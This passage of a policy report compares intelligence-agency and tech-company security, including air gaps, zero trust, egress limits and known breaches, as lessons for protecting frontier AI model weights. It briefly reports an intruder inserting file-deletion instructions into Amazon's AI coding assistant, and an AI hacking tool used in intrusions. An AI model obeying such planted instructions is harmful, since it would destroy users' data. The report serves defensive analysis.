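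A transfer point blocks a lot of malware and many accidental leaks. It is less reliable against a malicious file that meets all the transfer rules, such as an official software update that someone has corrupted at the supplier. Even so, malware that enters through a diode can't send stolen files back the same way, so the thief needs a second route out. This is probably the greatest advantage a classified network has over a well-run company network.

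Staff read the most sensitive intelligence in rooms with reinforced walls, alarms and soundproofing, and leave their phones outside. Some rooms also have shielding to contain the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off. These measures protect against burglars, hidden microphones and eavesdroppers in the next building. They can't stop authorised staff from memorising documents, and they don't always stop them from carrying papers out.

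Agencies protect a few especially dangerous things, including nuclear weapons and some encryption keys, by requiring two authorised people to be present. After the contractor Edward Snowden copied large numbers of the NSA's files, the agency's director said in 2013 that it would extend such a rule to its system administrators. Like Google's code review, the rule can fail if the two people are working together or the second is not paying attention.

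### One request through both designs

The table shows a typical sequence of steps in each design when an employee wants to read a secret file, though the details differ between agencies and between Google's systems.

| Stage | Google | Classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a screen | Opens a company laptop in any location | Enters a guarded building, leaves the phone outside and goes into a secure room |
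| Checking the device | A gateway looks up the laptop's certificate and trust tier | The network accepts approved terminals on its own cables or encrypted links |
| Checking the person | Password and security key | Card or token and a secret code, with a security clearance behind them |
| Deciding on the file | Software compares the request with the rules for that file | Software and managers check the clearance and whether the person's job requires the file |
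| Delivering the file | A reviewed program sends it over an encrypted connection | A server sends it over the separate network |
| Taking a copy away | Possible over the internet unless another control blocks it | Requires a transfer point, an authorised drive or printer, or smuggling |

A hacker abroad who has stolen only an employee's password fails against both designs. At Google, a hacker who has also put hidden malware on the employee's computer can wait for the employee to log in, read the file with the employee's permissions and send it out over the internet. On the classified network, the hacker must first get the malware inside, perhaps through a supplier, and then find a way to get the file out. States have carried out attacks like this, but they take far more time and money than an attack over the internet.

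A dishonest employee can read the file in either case. The classified network makes it harder to remove a large file, but Google's design may better limit how many other files the employee can open. Networks that rely on strong perimeter defences have often placed too few limits on people inside them.

Agencies have recognised this problem and are copying Google's approach, which is generally called zero trust. In 2022 the White House told civilian agencies to adopt it, along with logins that resist phishing, and the NSA now publishes guidelines for implementing it. The designs are technically compatible, since a company could run BeyondCorp's checks inside an isolated network.

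### Patching and the NSA outage

Isolation makes serious flaws harder to fix. Engineers on an ordinary company network can get a fix directly from the maker and install it from anywhere. On a classified network, someone has to bring the fix through a transfer point and test it on equipment that may be old, and only people with clearances can repair what goes wrong.

NSANet, which NSA employees use to exchange classified information, was working only intermittently on Tuesday, November 17, 2026. Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, reported that the agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters so that tens of thousands of people wouldn't log in at once. One source said the network had been unstable for weeks. By that evening the agency had closed the campus to most employees. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations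 following internal network disruptions*, reported that operations were mostly back to normal on Friday, after three days of disruption.

The NSA's public statement mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart properly after fixes to PHP, a widely used programming language. A source familiar with the situation confirmed this account to Matishak (*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026).

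No public evidence points to an intrusion. Clayton told a House committee that the NSA outage and other recent failures were separate problems with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) quoted Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as saying there was "zero evidence" of hostile involvement in any of them. Administration officials had a clear reason to reassure the public, so Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, is more persuasive. He said the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems, although investigators still needed to fully explain the incidents.

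A faulty update is by far the best-supported explanation of the NSA outage. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to test the official explanation, but coincidence is weak evidence when many organisations are installing urgent fixes at the same time.

The NSA's patching speed is harder to judge. Officials haven't said which fixes were involved or when the agency began installing them, and the weeks of instability could mean the work started well before the network failed. Google's most trusted laptops must be updated within a few business days, but that isn't directly comparable, because updating a laptop is easier than updating the servers behind a large network. A fair comparison would need the time each organisation took to fix the same flaw on similar machines.

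Large companies also break their systems when they change them. Microsoft had a worldwide outage of about a day the week before, which a senior company official blamed on a months-old bug. Apple's music service and app store failed after an internal update on the same day as NSANet. The NSA's outage was longer, at three days, but these are too few cases to show that agencies handle updates worse.

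A slow fix is also less dangerous on an isolated network. When a PHP flaw becomes public, attackers can start trying it on every public website within hours, but they can't reach NSANet that way. The NSA can safely wait longer than Google, but not indefinitely, because someone who has already got inside could use the unfixed flaw to spread from one machine to another.

Updates would be a regular expense for an AI company that copied the agencies' design. AI researchers change their software constantly, and leaving a research cluster idle for three days would waste a great deal of computing. A simpler system would need fewer fixes, and in the talk *Security*, Thiergart argued that reaching SL5 requires radically simpler systems because each additional component gives attackers another target.

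### Weights that serve customers

The agencies' strongest protection is that stolen data has no easy way out. A company that sells access to a model can't fully copy this, because each customer's question has to reach the chips that hold the weights and an answer has to come back. A data diode, which lets data through in only one direction, would block either the question or the answer.

The company can instead put a guarded transfer point there that lets short pieces of text through and blocks everything else. The weights are a very large file, so a strict limit on outgoing data would slow down a thief who got inside. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind at SL4.

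How well this works depends on where the company puts the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up one terabyte and the service sends out 10 billion two-kilobyte answers a week. Normal traffic is then 20 terabytes a week, which matches the size of the weights in less than nine hours, so a single limit for the whole service would offer little protection. But if the company spreads the work evenly over 1,000 groups of machines and limits each to its normal traffic, a thief who controls one group needs about 350 days to send out the weights. Controlling ten groups cuts this to 35 days, and also compressing the weights to half their size cuts it to about 17.5 days.

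In practice the theft would take longer, because a thief who used all of a group's outgoing traffic would leave its customers without answers, and someone would soon notice. The limit mainly gives the company time to detect a theft, so it is only as useful as its monitoring. It also does not prevent distillation, which needs only the answers that customers receive.

Special hardware could protect the weights further. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, for software that the chip has checked. Even the machine's administrator then shouldn't be able to copy the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what AI security most needs, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It ranks confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof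 hardware module for storing weights eighth. These are recommendations for future work, so companies probably can't yet rely on such hardware to make up for the missing air gap.

Thiergart left open whether a company could keep serving customers at SL5 at all. A model for internal research avoids that problem, but its researchers would still have to work much more like intelligence staff. Thiergart thought the strict compartments typical of secret programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. A company could accept these drawbacks for one model during its most sensitive months and serve customers with an older one. To sell the newer model too, it would have to move or copy the weights to machines that customers can reach.

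## Break-ins by foreign states at agencies and at companies

Foreign hackers have broken into American agencies and large technology companies many times since 2008. In most of the best-known cases, they got in through something less well guarded, such as a supplier, a forgotten test account or old software. An organisation could therefore protect its main copy of a model's weights very well and still have them stolen through a contractor.

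### Break-ins at agencies

The worst publicly known infection of classified networks began in 2008, when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The malware spread through the classified and unclassified networks of Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region. It copied itself onto other drives, and NSA analysts spotted it when it tried to contact an outside computer for instructions. William Lynn, who later disclosed the incident, blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming it, and other officials told reporters they suspected Russia. Cleaning the networks took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned flash drives for a time.

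The government has never said publicly whether any secret files got out in the 2008 infection. No comparable foreign break-in at a classified network has become public since, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the government can classify such incidents. It took two years to officially confirm the 2008 infection.

Civilian agencies have a much worse public record. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the federal government, disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees. They had also taken background investigation files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The files included the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health treatment. The hackers used a login stolen from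 a contractor that carried out background checks. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, while China blamed criminals. A House committee concluded in 2016 that basic controls and a faster response to earlier warnings could have prevented the theft or greatly reduced it.

This theft is relevant to proposals by Nevo and Feith, who both want the government to help vet AI companies' staff. Vetting would put details of employees' debts and foreign relatives into government files, which a foreign intelligence service could use to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. The same failure needn't happen again, because the Office of Personnel Management kept its files on ordinary networks and the Defense Department has since taken over most background investigations. But a company that accepts help with vetting has good reason to ask where the government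 will store the results.

The NSA has also lost some of its most valuable files. In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that outside experts traced to the agency. The next year, North Korean and Russian hackers used one of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks that disrupted hospitals, factories and shipping around the world. Nobody has publicly established whether foreign hackers broke in, an employee leaked the tools or an NSA operator left them on a hacked computer, so this may not have been a break-in. It is still the closest government equivalent to losing model weights, because anyone with a copy could use the tools, the NSA had no way to take them back, and most of the harm was to people outside the agency.

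In December 2024 the Treasury told Congress that Chinese state hackers had gained access to employees' computers and unclassified documents. The hackers used a digital key they had stolen from BeyondTrust, a company whose software lets technicians repair computers remotely. Bloomberg later reported that they got into more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files, including material on sanctions and foreign investment. None of this was classified, but advance knowledge of sanctions is useful to a country that may face them.

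The following March, the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese contract hackers and police officers over a wider set of intrusions. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers who targeted key US infrastructure charged by Justice Department*, two of the 12 allegedly took part in the Treasury attack, which Microsoft attributed to a group it calls Silk Typhoon. None had been arrested at the time, so no court had tested the evidence.

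The federal courts confirmed in August 2025 that hackers had attacked their electronic filing system, after Politico reported a break-in. The system holds sealed indictments, search warrants and documents that may identify secret informants, so a thief could warn suspects or find witnesses. Politico reported that the hackers used weaknesses the courts had known about since a break-in in 2020. The New York Times reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible, but officials haven't publicly confirmed who did it or exactly what they took. The judiciary runs its own computers, so this failure is very weak evidence about the defences of the Treasury or the NSA.

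### The intrusions of November 2026

Three more federal intrusions became public within a week in November 2026, and officials have not publicly blamed a foreign state for any of them. The one with the strongest signs of state involvement affected a system for studying public information used by the CIA and two other agencies, which The Straits Times identifies as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The hackers apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year for defensive work. Two people familiar with the matter said that the use of Artex and other early signs suggested China was involved. The use of Artex is weak evidence of this, because the tool is publicly available and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses.

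Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed the breach and quoted a source who said the exposure was limited. Ben Bernstein, of the security company Huntress, told Starks that it could still matter because a foreign service that can see what analysts are searching for learns what American intelligence cares about and what it is missing. He added that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the internet. A company that sells access to its model has the same problem, since it also has to stay connected.

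The FBI intrusion may have exposed more sensitive material. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) describes the target, the National Crime Information Center, as a nationwide police database of fugitives, missing people, stolen property and criminal histories. Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026) says the attack took place on a Thursday, which would be November 19. President Trump appeared to confirm the attack, but the FBI declined to comment, and neither the culprit nor the extent of the damage is publicly known.

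An earlier FBI case may be more worrying for AI companies. According to ABC News, the bureau disclosed in March 2026 that it had found "suspicious activities" on an internal system holding sensitive information about surveillance and investigations. A foreign service with access to such a system might learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. If the FBI also kept its warnings to AI companies there, the service could learn which of its operations against those companies had failed. The FBI hasn't said that any of this happened.

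Staff at the Department of Agriculture took several systems offline after the department's security centre detected an incident. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* that it was unclear who was responsible or whether any data had been taken. One of the affected systems handles payments to farmers, according to ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). The incident may turn out to have nothing to do with a foreign state.

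Criminals caused several of the year's other federal breaches. In August, according to Greig, a ransomware attack on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives reached a system with information about the targets of investigations. In September, the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into the FBI's jobs website and claimed to have taken data on every employee. A system that criminals can enter is unlikely to keep out an intelligence service. Some agencies hold sensitive files on systems that would probably fall short of SL3, the level at which RAND expects a developer to stop crime syndicates.

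### Break-ins at technology companies

The attack on Google that led to BeyondCorp is the best-documented theft by foreign hackers at a leading technology company. Google detected it in December 2009 and disclosed it in January 2010. According to press accounts, an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message and opened a page that used a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer to take over the computer. From there the hackers reached the computers of software developers at headquarters and stole code from the program that handled users' passwords.

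Google said one aim of the attack was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that the hackers got only limited information from two accounts. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that the hackers had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance of Google's users. If the report is right, the break-in at Google exposed sensitive government counterintelligence work, because China could have used the database to find out which of its agents the American government suspected. Google traced the attack to China but did not formally accuse the Chinese government, which denied involvement.

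Google immediately encrypted Gmail connections by default and announced that it would stop censoring search results in China. It also built up a team to track state hackers, and later began warning users those hackers had targeted. The Washington Post reported in February 2010 that Google was arranging for the NSA to help it analyse the attack. The NSA refuses to confirm or deny this. If it is true, even Google, the company sceptics favour as an example, wanted government help when it faced a serious foreign attack.

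America and Britain carried out the largest publicly known state intrusion at Google since then. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had copied data as it travelled unencrypted between Google's data centres overseas. Google then hurried to encrypt those links. The episode is good evidence of the NSA's skill at finding weak points, and it explains why some engineers would hesitate to show the agency their designs.

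No theft from Google by foreign hackers as serious as the one in 2009 has become public since. Google is an attractive target, so this is fairly good evidence that its new defences work, although it might not have noticed or announced every theft. Criminals copied business contacts from its Salesforce system in 2025, but that material was far less sensitive than what was stolen in 2009.

Microsoft's record is worse. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on a limited number of Microsoft accounts, making few attempts to avoid notice, until they got into one. That account belonged to an old test system and didn't require a second login check. An old test application on that system still had powerful permissions on Microsoft's corporate network, and the hackers used them to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal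 staff. They were apparently trying at first to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and announced it a week later.

Microsoft said in March 2024 that the hackers had used secrets from the stolen email to reach some of its source code and internal systems. In April CISA ordered federal agencies to check for stolen passwords, because the hackers had taken some of the agencies' correspondence with Microsoft. Microsoft is one of the world's largest sellers of security products, yet an account that could lead to its executives' email lacked multifactor login, a basic protection that RAND lists at SL1, its lowest level. In a separate case earlier in 2023, Chinese hackers stole government email from Microsoft's cloud.

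Amazon has no publicly known theft by a foreign state on the scale of Google's or Microsoft's. Its most instructive recent case was probably in July 2025, when an intruder used a badly configured code repository to insert instructions into Amazon's AI coding assistant telling it to delete users' files. Amazon released that version to the public. Amazon said no customer lost anything, and nobody has publicly linked the intruder to a government. But an attacker who can change a company's published software could do far more damage with a change that was harder to notice.

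### Break-ins at the AI developers

OpenAI's most important known loss of research secrets came in early 2023. A hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?* adds that OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

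That belief may be correct, but a young company has few ways of checking it. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods or equipment from another case, so OpenAI gave up a chance to test its conclusion. The intrusion also supports RAND's view that companies will find it much harder to protect the techniques behind a model than its weights. Researchers have to discuss their methods to do their jobs, and a forum is convenient for that.

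In 2026 hackers reached OpenAI by putting malicious code into packages its engineers used from npm, a public library of ready-made software. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the company isolated the affected systems, replaced login details and restricted new software releases while it investigated. It also replaced the certificates that mark its desktop programs as genuine, so Mac users had to update those programs by June 12. The attack hit many organisations at once, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* identifies this danger in frontier developers' long lists of outside software. The Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI later that year were a small private team, which is a further reason to doubt that the company could keep out a well-funded state.

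Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it limited access when it announced the model on April 7, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access that day, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic told The Next Web that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had gone any further.

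These people could use the model, but there is no sign that they copied its weights. Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen a copy. The case still suggests that the company had weak control over its suppliers. If a few enthusiasts could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service that recruited the right contractor probably could have too.

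### Whether anyone has stolen closed weights

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights (those the developer keeps to itself) as of December 2025, although it noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, including the one involving Microsoft's email. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that Faisal described on December 5, 2026, still treated the theft of the companies' most advanced models as a future danger.

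This is compatible with RAND's count of one or two leading models that have leaked. The best-known leak was in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Both companies permanently lost control of their weights, but neither leak required a break-in because the people responsible had received the weights legitimately.

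The American advisory on distillation, which Townsend (2026) covered in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, is a further hint that the models' weights have not been stolen. A Chinese company that already had the weights would have less reason to send large numbers of disguised questions. The hint is weak, because an intelligence service might steal a model and keep it for its own use.

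The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence that ordinary criminals haven't stolen model weights, since they would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom. It is much weaker evidence about states, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a careful spy would run the stolen model on a private network and tell nobody. RAND's experts said most top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a theft could easily have happened without appearing in any published list.

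### Why counting cases misleads

A simple tally of these break-ins can be unreliable, as a Justice Department correction in August 2026 illustrates. Such a tally would make agencies look much worse than companies.

On August 26 the department announced that it had seized internet domains used by QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the group's employer as a private firm in Nanjing. The announcement listed seven public bodies as victims, so Kelly (2026) reported that the hackers had "successfully breached" NASA, the Senate and others (*US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*). Two days later the department changed "victims" to "targets", explaining that the hackers had targeted all seven but compromised only some (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*).

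The FBI's affidavit and a separate official advisory support the following account.

| Body on the original list | What officials have confirmed |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Intrusions at three national laboratories in September 2024 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Intrusion in September 2024 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Intrusion at one of its agencies in September 2024, possibly the NIH itself |
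| NASA | Failed attempt, because NASA had already patched the software |
| Senate | Failed attempt in March 2026 |
| Federal Reserve | Targeted, with no confirmed intrusion |
| Department of Justice | Targeted, with no confirmed intrusion |

The count of victims has fallen from seven to three, and even three depends on how one counts. Only two departments had confirmed intrusions, because the NIH is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Counting separate organisations gives four or five, because the affidavit's phrase "NIH, an HHS agency" could describe one organisation or two. Three of those four or five are national laboratories, which outside organisations usually manage for the government. Excluding the laboratories from the government's count leaves only one or two victims.

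The mistake also obscured good evidence for NASA's defences, because the original announcement listed NASA among the victims when it had kept the hackers out by patching in time. NASA's success doesn't show that it is better defended than the laboratories, though. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, reports that the September 2024 intrusions used zero-days in products from Ivanti, a software company. No fix existed yet for the laboratories to install.

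News reports can add false cases in other ways. Starks lists the NSA among security agencies with recent intrusions, but the article linked for that case is about outages, and officials blamed the NSA's outage on failed updates.

Officials named the agencies in the QTFY case but few of the companies. According to Vicens and Satter, the advisory described thefts in May 2024 from unnamed defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. The affidavit also did not name a security device manufacturer that the group had broken into. A reader compiling a list of victims could therefore include the agencies but easily miss the companies.

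The law adds to this imbalance. Federal agencies must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days of identifying it. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. A company that isn't listed usually has to notify people only if it loses their personal data. OpenAI said the forum hacker took no customer or partner data, and the public learned of the break-in from a newspaper more than a year later.

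Even laws written for AI may not make a theft of weights public. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights when it results in death or injury. A spy who quietly copied the weights would probably cause neither, at least at first. Companies also stay silent when they can. Google said in 2010 that the campaign that hit it had also hit at least 20 other large companies, but only a few, including Adobe, said publicly that they had been hit.

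Secrecy also affects comparisons within government. A civilian agency reports its failures to Congress, and the press often learns of them, while an intelligence agency can classify its own. The Department of Agriculture would therefore look worse than the NSA even if hackers broke into both equally often.

The number of publicly known break-ins is roughly the true number multiplied by the share the defender notices and the share of those it discloses. Suppose, with invented figures, that agencies and companies each suffer 20 break-ins. Agencies notice half of theirs and disclose 80% of those, so the public hears of eight. Companies notice 80% but disclose only a quarter of those, so the public hears of four. Agencies then seem to be broken into twice as often, although the true numbers are equal. If the companies got worse at detection and noticed only 40%, the public would hear of two and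 might think the companies had improved.

Agencies and companies also hold different things. Foreign intelligence services attack the State Department for diplomatic messages and the FBI for the information it holds about their spies, and would do so however well Google defended itself. Some government systems also have to be open to many users. Thousands of police forces use the FBI's crime database, whereas a developer could limit direct access to its model weights to a small group. Losses from the database are therefore weak evidence of how well an agency would guard a single file, and the theft of business contacts from Google is weak evidence of how well it guards its models.

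A fair comparison would need rates, such as break-ins per system or per serious attempt, but nobody publishes comparable figures. In the 2023 financial year, federal agencies reported more than 32,000 security incidents and classed 11 of them as major. Many of the rest involved employees breaking rules on computer use. Google, Microsoft and Amazon publish no such total, and a company might not count a lost phone as an incident.

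Attempts are no easier to count. According to Kapko, QTFY's scanning program processed more than two million scanning and exploit tasks on one day in 2024. If each task counted as an attack, almost every large organisation would appear to stop close to 100% of attacks. The rate would be much lower if only the attempts that an analyst judged serious were counted, and it would depend heavily on the analyst.

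## Attacks that reached both sides, and who noticed them

Some hacking campaigns have hit agencies and companies with the same methods at about the same time, so differences in the attackers' skill can't explain why one side did better. The comparison is still imperfect, because the hackers decide which victims to pursue, and because in the three best-documented campaigns they got in through a company's product, so an agency's loss was partly a company's failure.

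These campaigns are most useful for comparing how well the two sides detect attacks. Detection matters for model weights because limits on outgoing data only slow a theft, giving the defender time to notice it.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Hackers broke into the company and altered the process that turns its code into a finished product. *Cybersecurity* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers did a trial run with harmless code in October 2019. From March 2020, Orion's official updates contained a hidden way in, so customers who followed the standard advice to install updates promptly exposed themselves. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded these updates, according to the Senate Select Committee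 on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022).

The hackers went further into only a small share of these networks: nine federal agencies and 100 private-sector groups, according to CBS News. These counts are weak evidence of which side had better defences, because the hackers already had a way into thousands of networks and picked the ones they wanted. A spy service would want a large share of the important agencies but only a few of the companies.

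One reported victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons. Fortune (2020) quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the attack affected unclassified systems. In DW's *Cyberattack on US Department of Energy* (2020), the Energy Department said the malware had reached only business networks and denied any effect on national security work. Neither account suggests that the hackers reached a classified network.

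The government's EINSTEIN system was supposed to catch attacks on civilian agencies. It watches traffic between the agencies and the internet and compares it with a list of known threats, such as the addresses of servers that hackers have used before. The SolarWinds malware was new, so nothing on the list matched it. The malware also arrived inside a genuine update from a trusted supplier, waited up to two weeks before doing anything, and disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic. GAO had criticised EINSTEIN in 2016 for relying on known threats and being unable to spot unusual behaviour. EINSTEIN could look for the malware's address only after somebody else had identified it.

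FireEye, a security company that investigates break-ins for its customers, discovered the attack. In late November 2020 its staff received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but staff checked and found that the employee hadn't registered one. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) said that more than 100 people then worked on the case almost around the clock. After running out of other leads, they took apart the Orion software and found the malicious code. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day.

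By then the malware had been spreading for about nine months, and SolarWinds had failed to notice intruders for more than 13. FireEye was also slow to notice the hackers. Mandia told senators they had been in its network for "several months", according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. They had taken the tools FireEye uses to test customers' defences. FireEye announced the theft within weeks and released more than 500 countermeasures so that other organisations could block the tools.

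One security firm found the intrusion, but about 100 other private victims did not, so the case doesn't show that companies are better at detection. Microsoft was one of those victims, and later said the hackers had viewed some of its source code. Mandia said the victims did not know they had been hacked until the police or a business partner told them.

An agency may also have come close to finding it first. Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion in May 2020, six months before FireEye's alert. The department brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, FireEye's investigations arm. They asked SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw, and the inquiry lapsed that summer. If this account is right, an agency saw the first sign, and several of the most skilled companies in the field failed to explain it.

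Agencies seem to have been worse at working out afterwards what had happened to them. SC Media reports that at least six lacked the records to identify suspicious activity connected with SolarWinds, and that only nine could say confidently whether there had been any. The White House told agencies in 2021 to keep better logs. By August 2023 only three of 23 had reached the required level, and GAO found 17 still in the lowest category, "not effective". The agencies blamed technical difficulties and a lack of staff, among other things. Those ratings are more than three years old, but they fit with a 2023 test in which official red-teamers went unnoticed inside a civilian agency for months.

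### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023 Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents.

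When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email, an identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key from 2016, so it could make its own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant the business email service accepted it too. The hackers could open almost any mailbox on the service, however strong its password.

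The State Department noticed the intrusion first. Its analysts had recorded which programs normally opened its mailboxes and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when any other program did. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated anyway. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

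| Victim | Earliest known access | How it found out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | June 13 | Its own analysts, on June 15 | 2 days |
| Commerce Department | June 6 | Microsoft told it on June 23 | 17 days |
| Microsoft | Around May 15, possibly earlier | The State Department told it on June 16 | About a month |

The June 13 date comes from what the State Department told the FBI early in the investigation, so the true gap may be longer. The State and Commerce Departments are both civilian agencies, and the same hackers attacked them through the same Microsoft service. The main known difference is that the State Department had bought the log and had staff who studied it. The Commerce Department couldn't properly reconstruct the theft afterwards, because Microsoft had not collected the premium records for customers without the licence. Microsoft has since stopped charging extra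 for this kind of log.

Fast detection did not save the State Department's email. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 of its messages, and only Microsoft could cancel the key.

Microsoft had missed several chances to prevent or notice the attack. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced these keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old, and no way of recognising a token that its own system hadn't issued. Also in 2021, Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft thinks the hackers may have got the key through this breach, but it has no direct evidence. It investigated 46 theories without finding out how they got it.

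The key, a secret file that Microsoft should have isolated, is probably the closest thing to model weights that a large cloud company is known to have lost to a foreign state. Microsoft learned of the theft only because the hackers used the key on Microsoft's own service, where a customer could see the effects. If spies ran stolen weights on their own computers, the company would see no such sign. If the hackers took the key in 2021, Microsoft didn't know about the theft for about two years.

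The Cyber Safety Review Board also asked the other large American cloud companies how they would have handled such an attack. Google recorded most tokens in a database when it issued them, so its systems could reject any token that wasn't listed. It also replaced keys automatically where possible. Amazon's cloud service gave each user or role separate keys and derived narrower keys from them that could approve only a specific request. Oracle gave each customer a separate pair of keys, so stealing one pair wouldn't open every account. The board found that the other companies had controls Microsoft lacked, and that these could have blocked or revealed the attack.

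Google's analysts linked Storm-0558 to the group that broke into Google in 2009. That group had looked for login code and the places where companies kept their keys. Google rebuilt its identity system in response, while Microsoft, in the board's view, did not do enough to modernise its own. This supports the sceptics' high opinion of Google, but it is evidence about design rather than results. The companies described their own systems to the board, and nobody tested whether Storm-0558 could have found another way in.

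The same report is evidence against extending that opinion to leading technology companies in general. The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the attack should never have happened. It also pointed to the Russian theft of Microsoft executives' email a few months later. Robert Joyce, a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had since seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve, so the verdict may be out of date. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members, which ended their work on Salt Typhoon, another Chinese campaign.

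### SharePoint

SharePoint is a Microsoft program for storing and sharing documents. Customers can run it on their own servers or use it in Microsoft's cloud. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in the self-hosted version to break into organisations around the world. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China, which also used the flaws to spread ransomware.

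The nuclear weapons agency was a victim again. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quoted a source who knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. According to The Jerusalem Post, an Energy Department spokesperson said the attack began affecting the department on July 18 but reached very few systems, partly because the department uses Microsoft's cloud widely. This explanation is plausible because the flaws did not affect the cloud version of SharePoint, though the department had an interest in playing down the damage.

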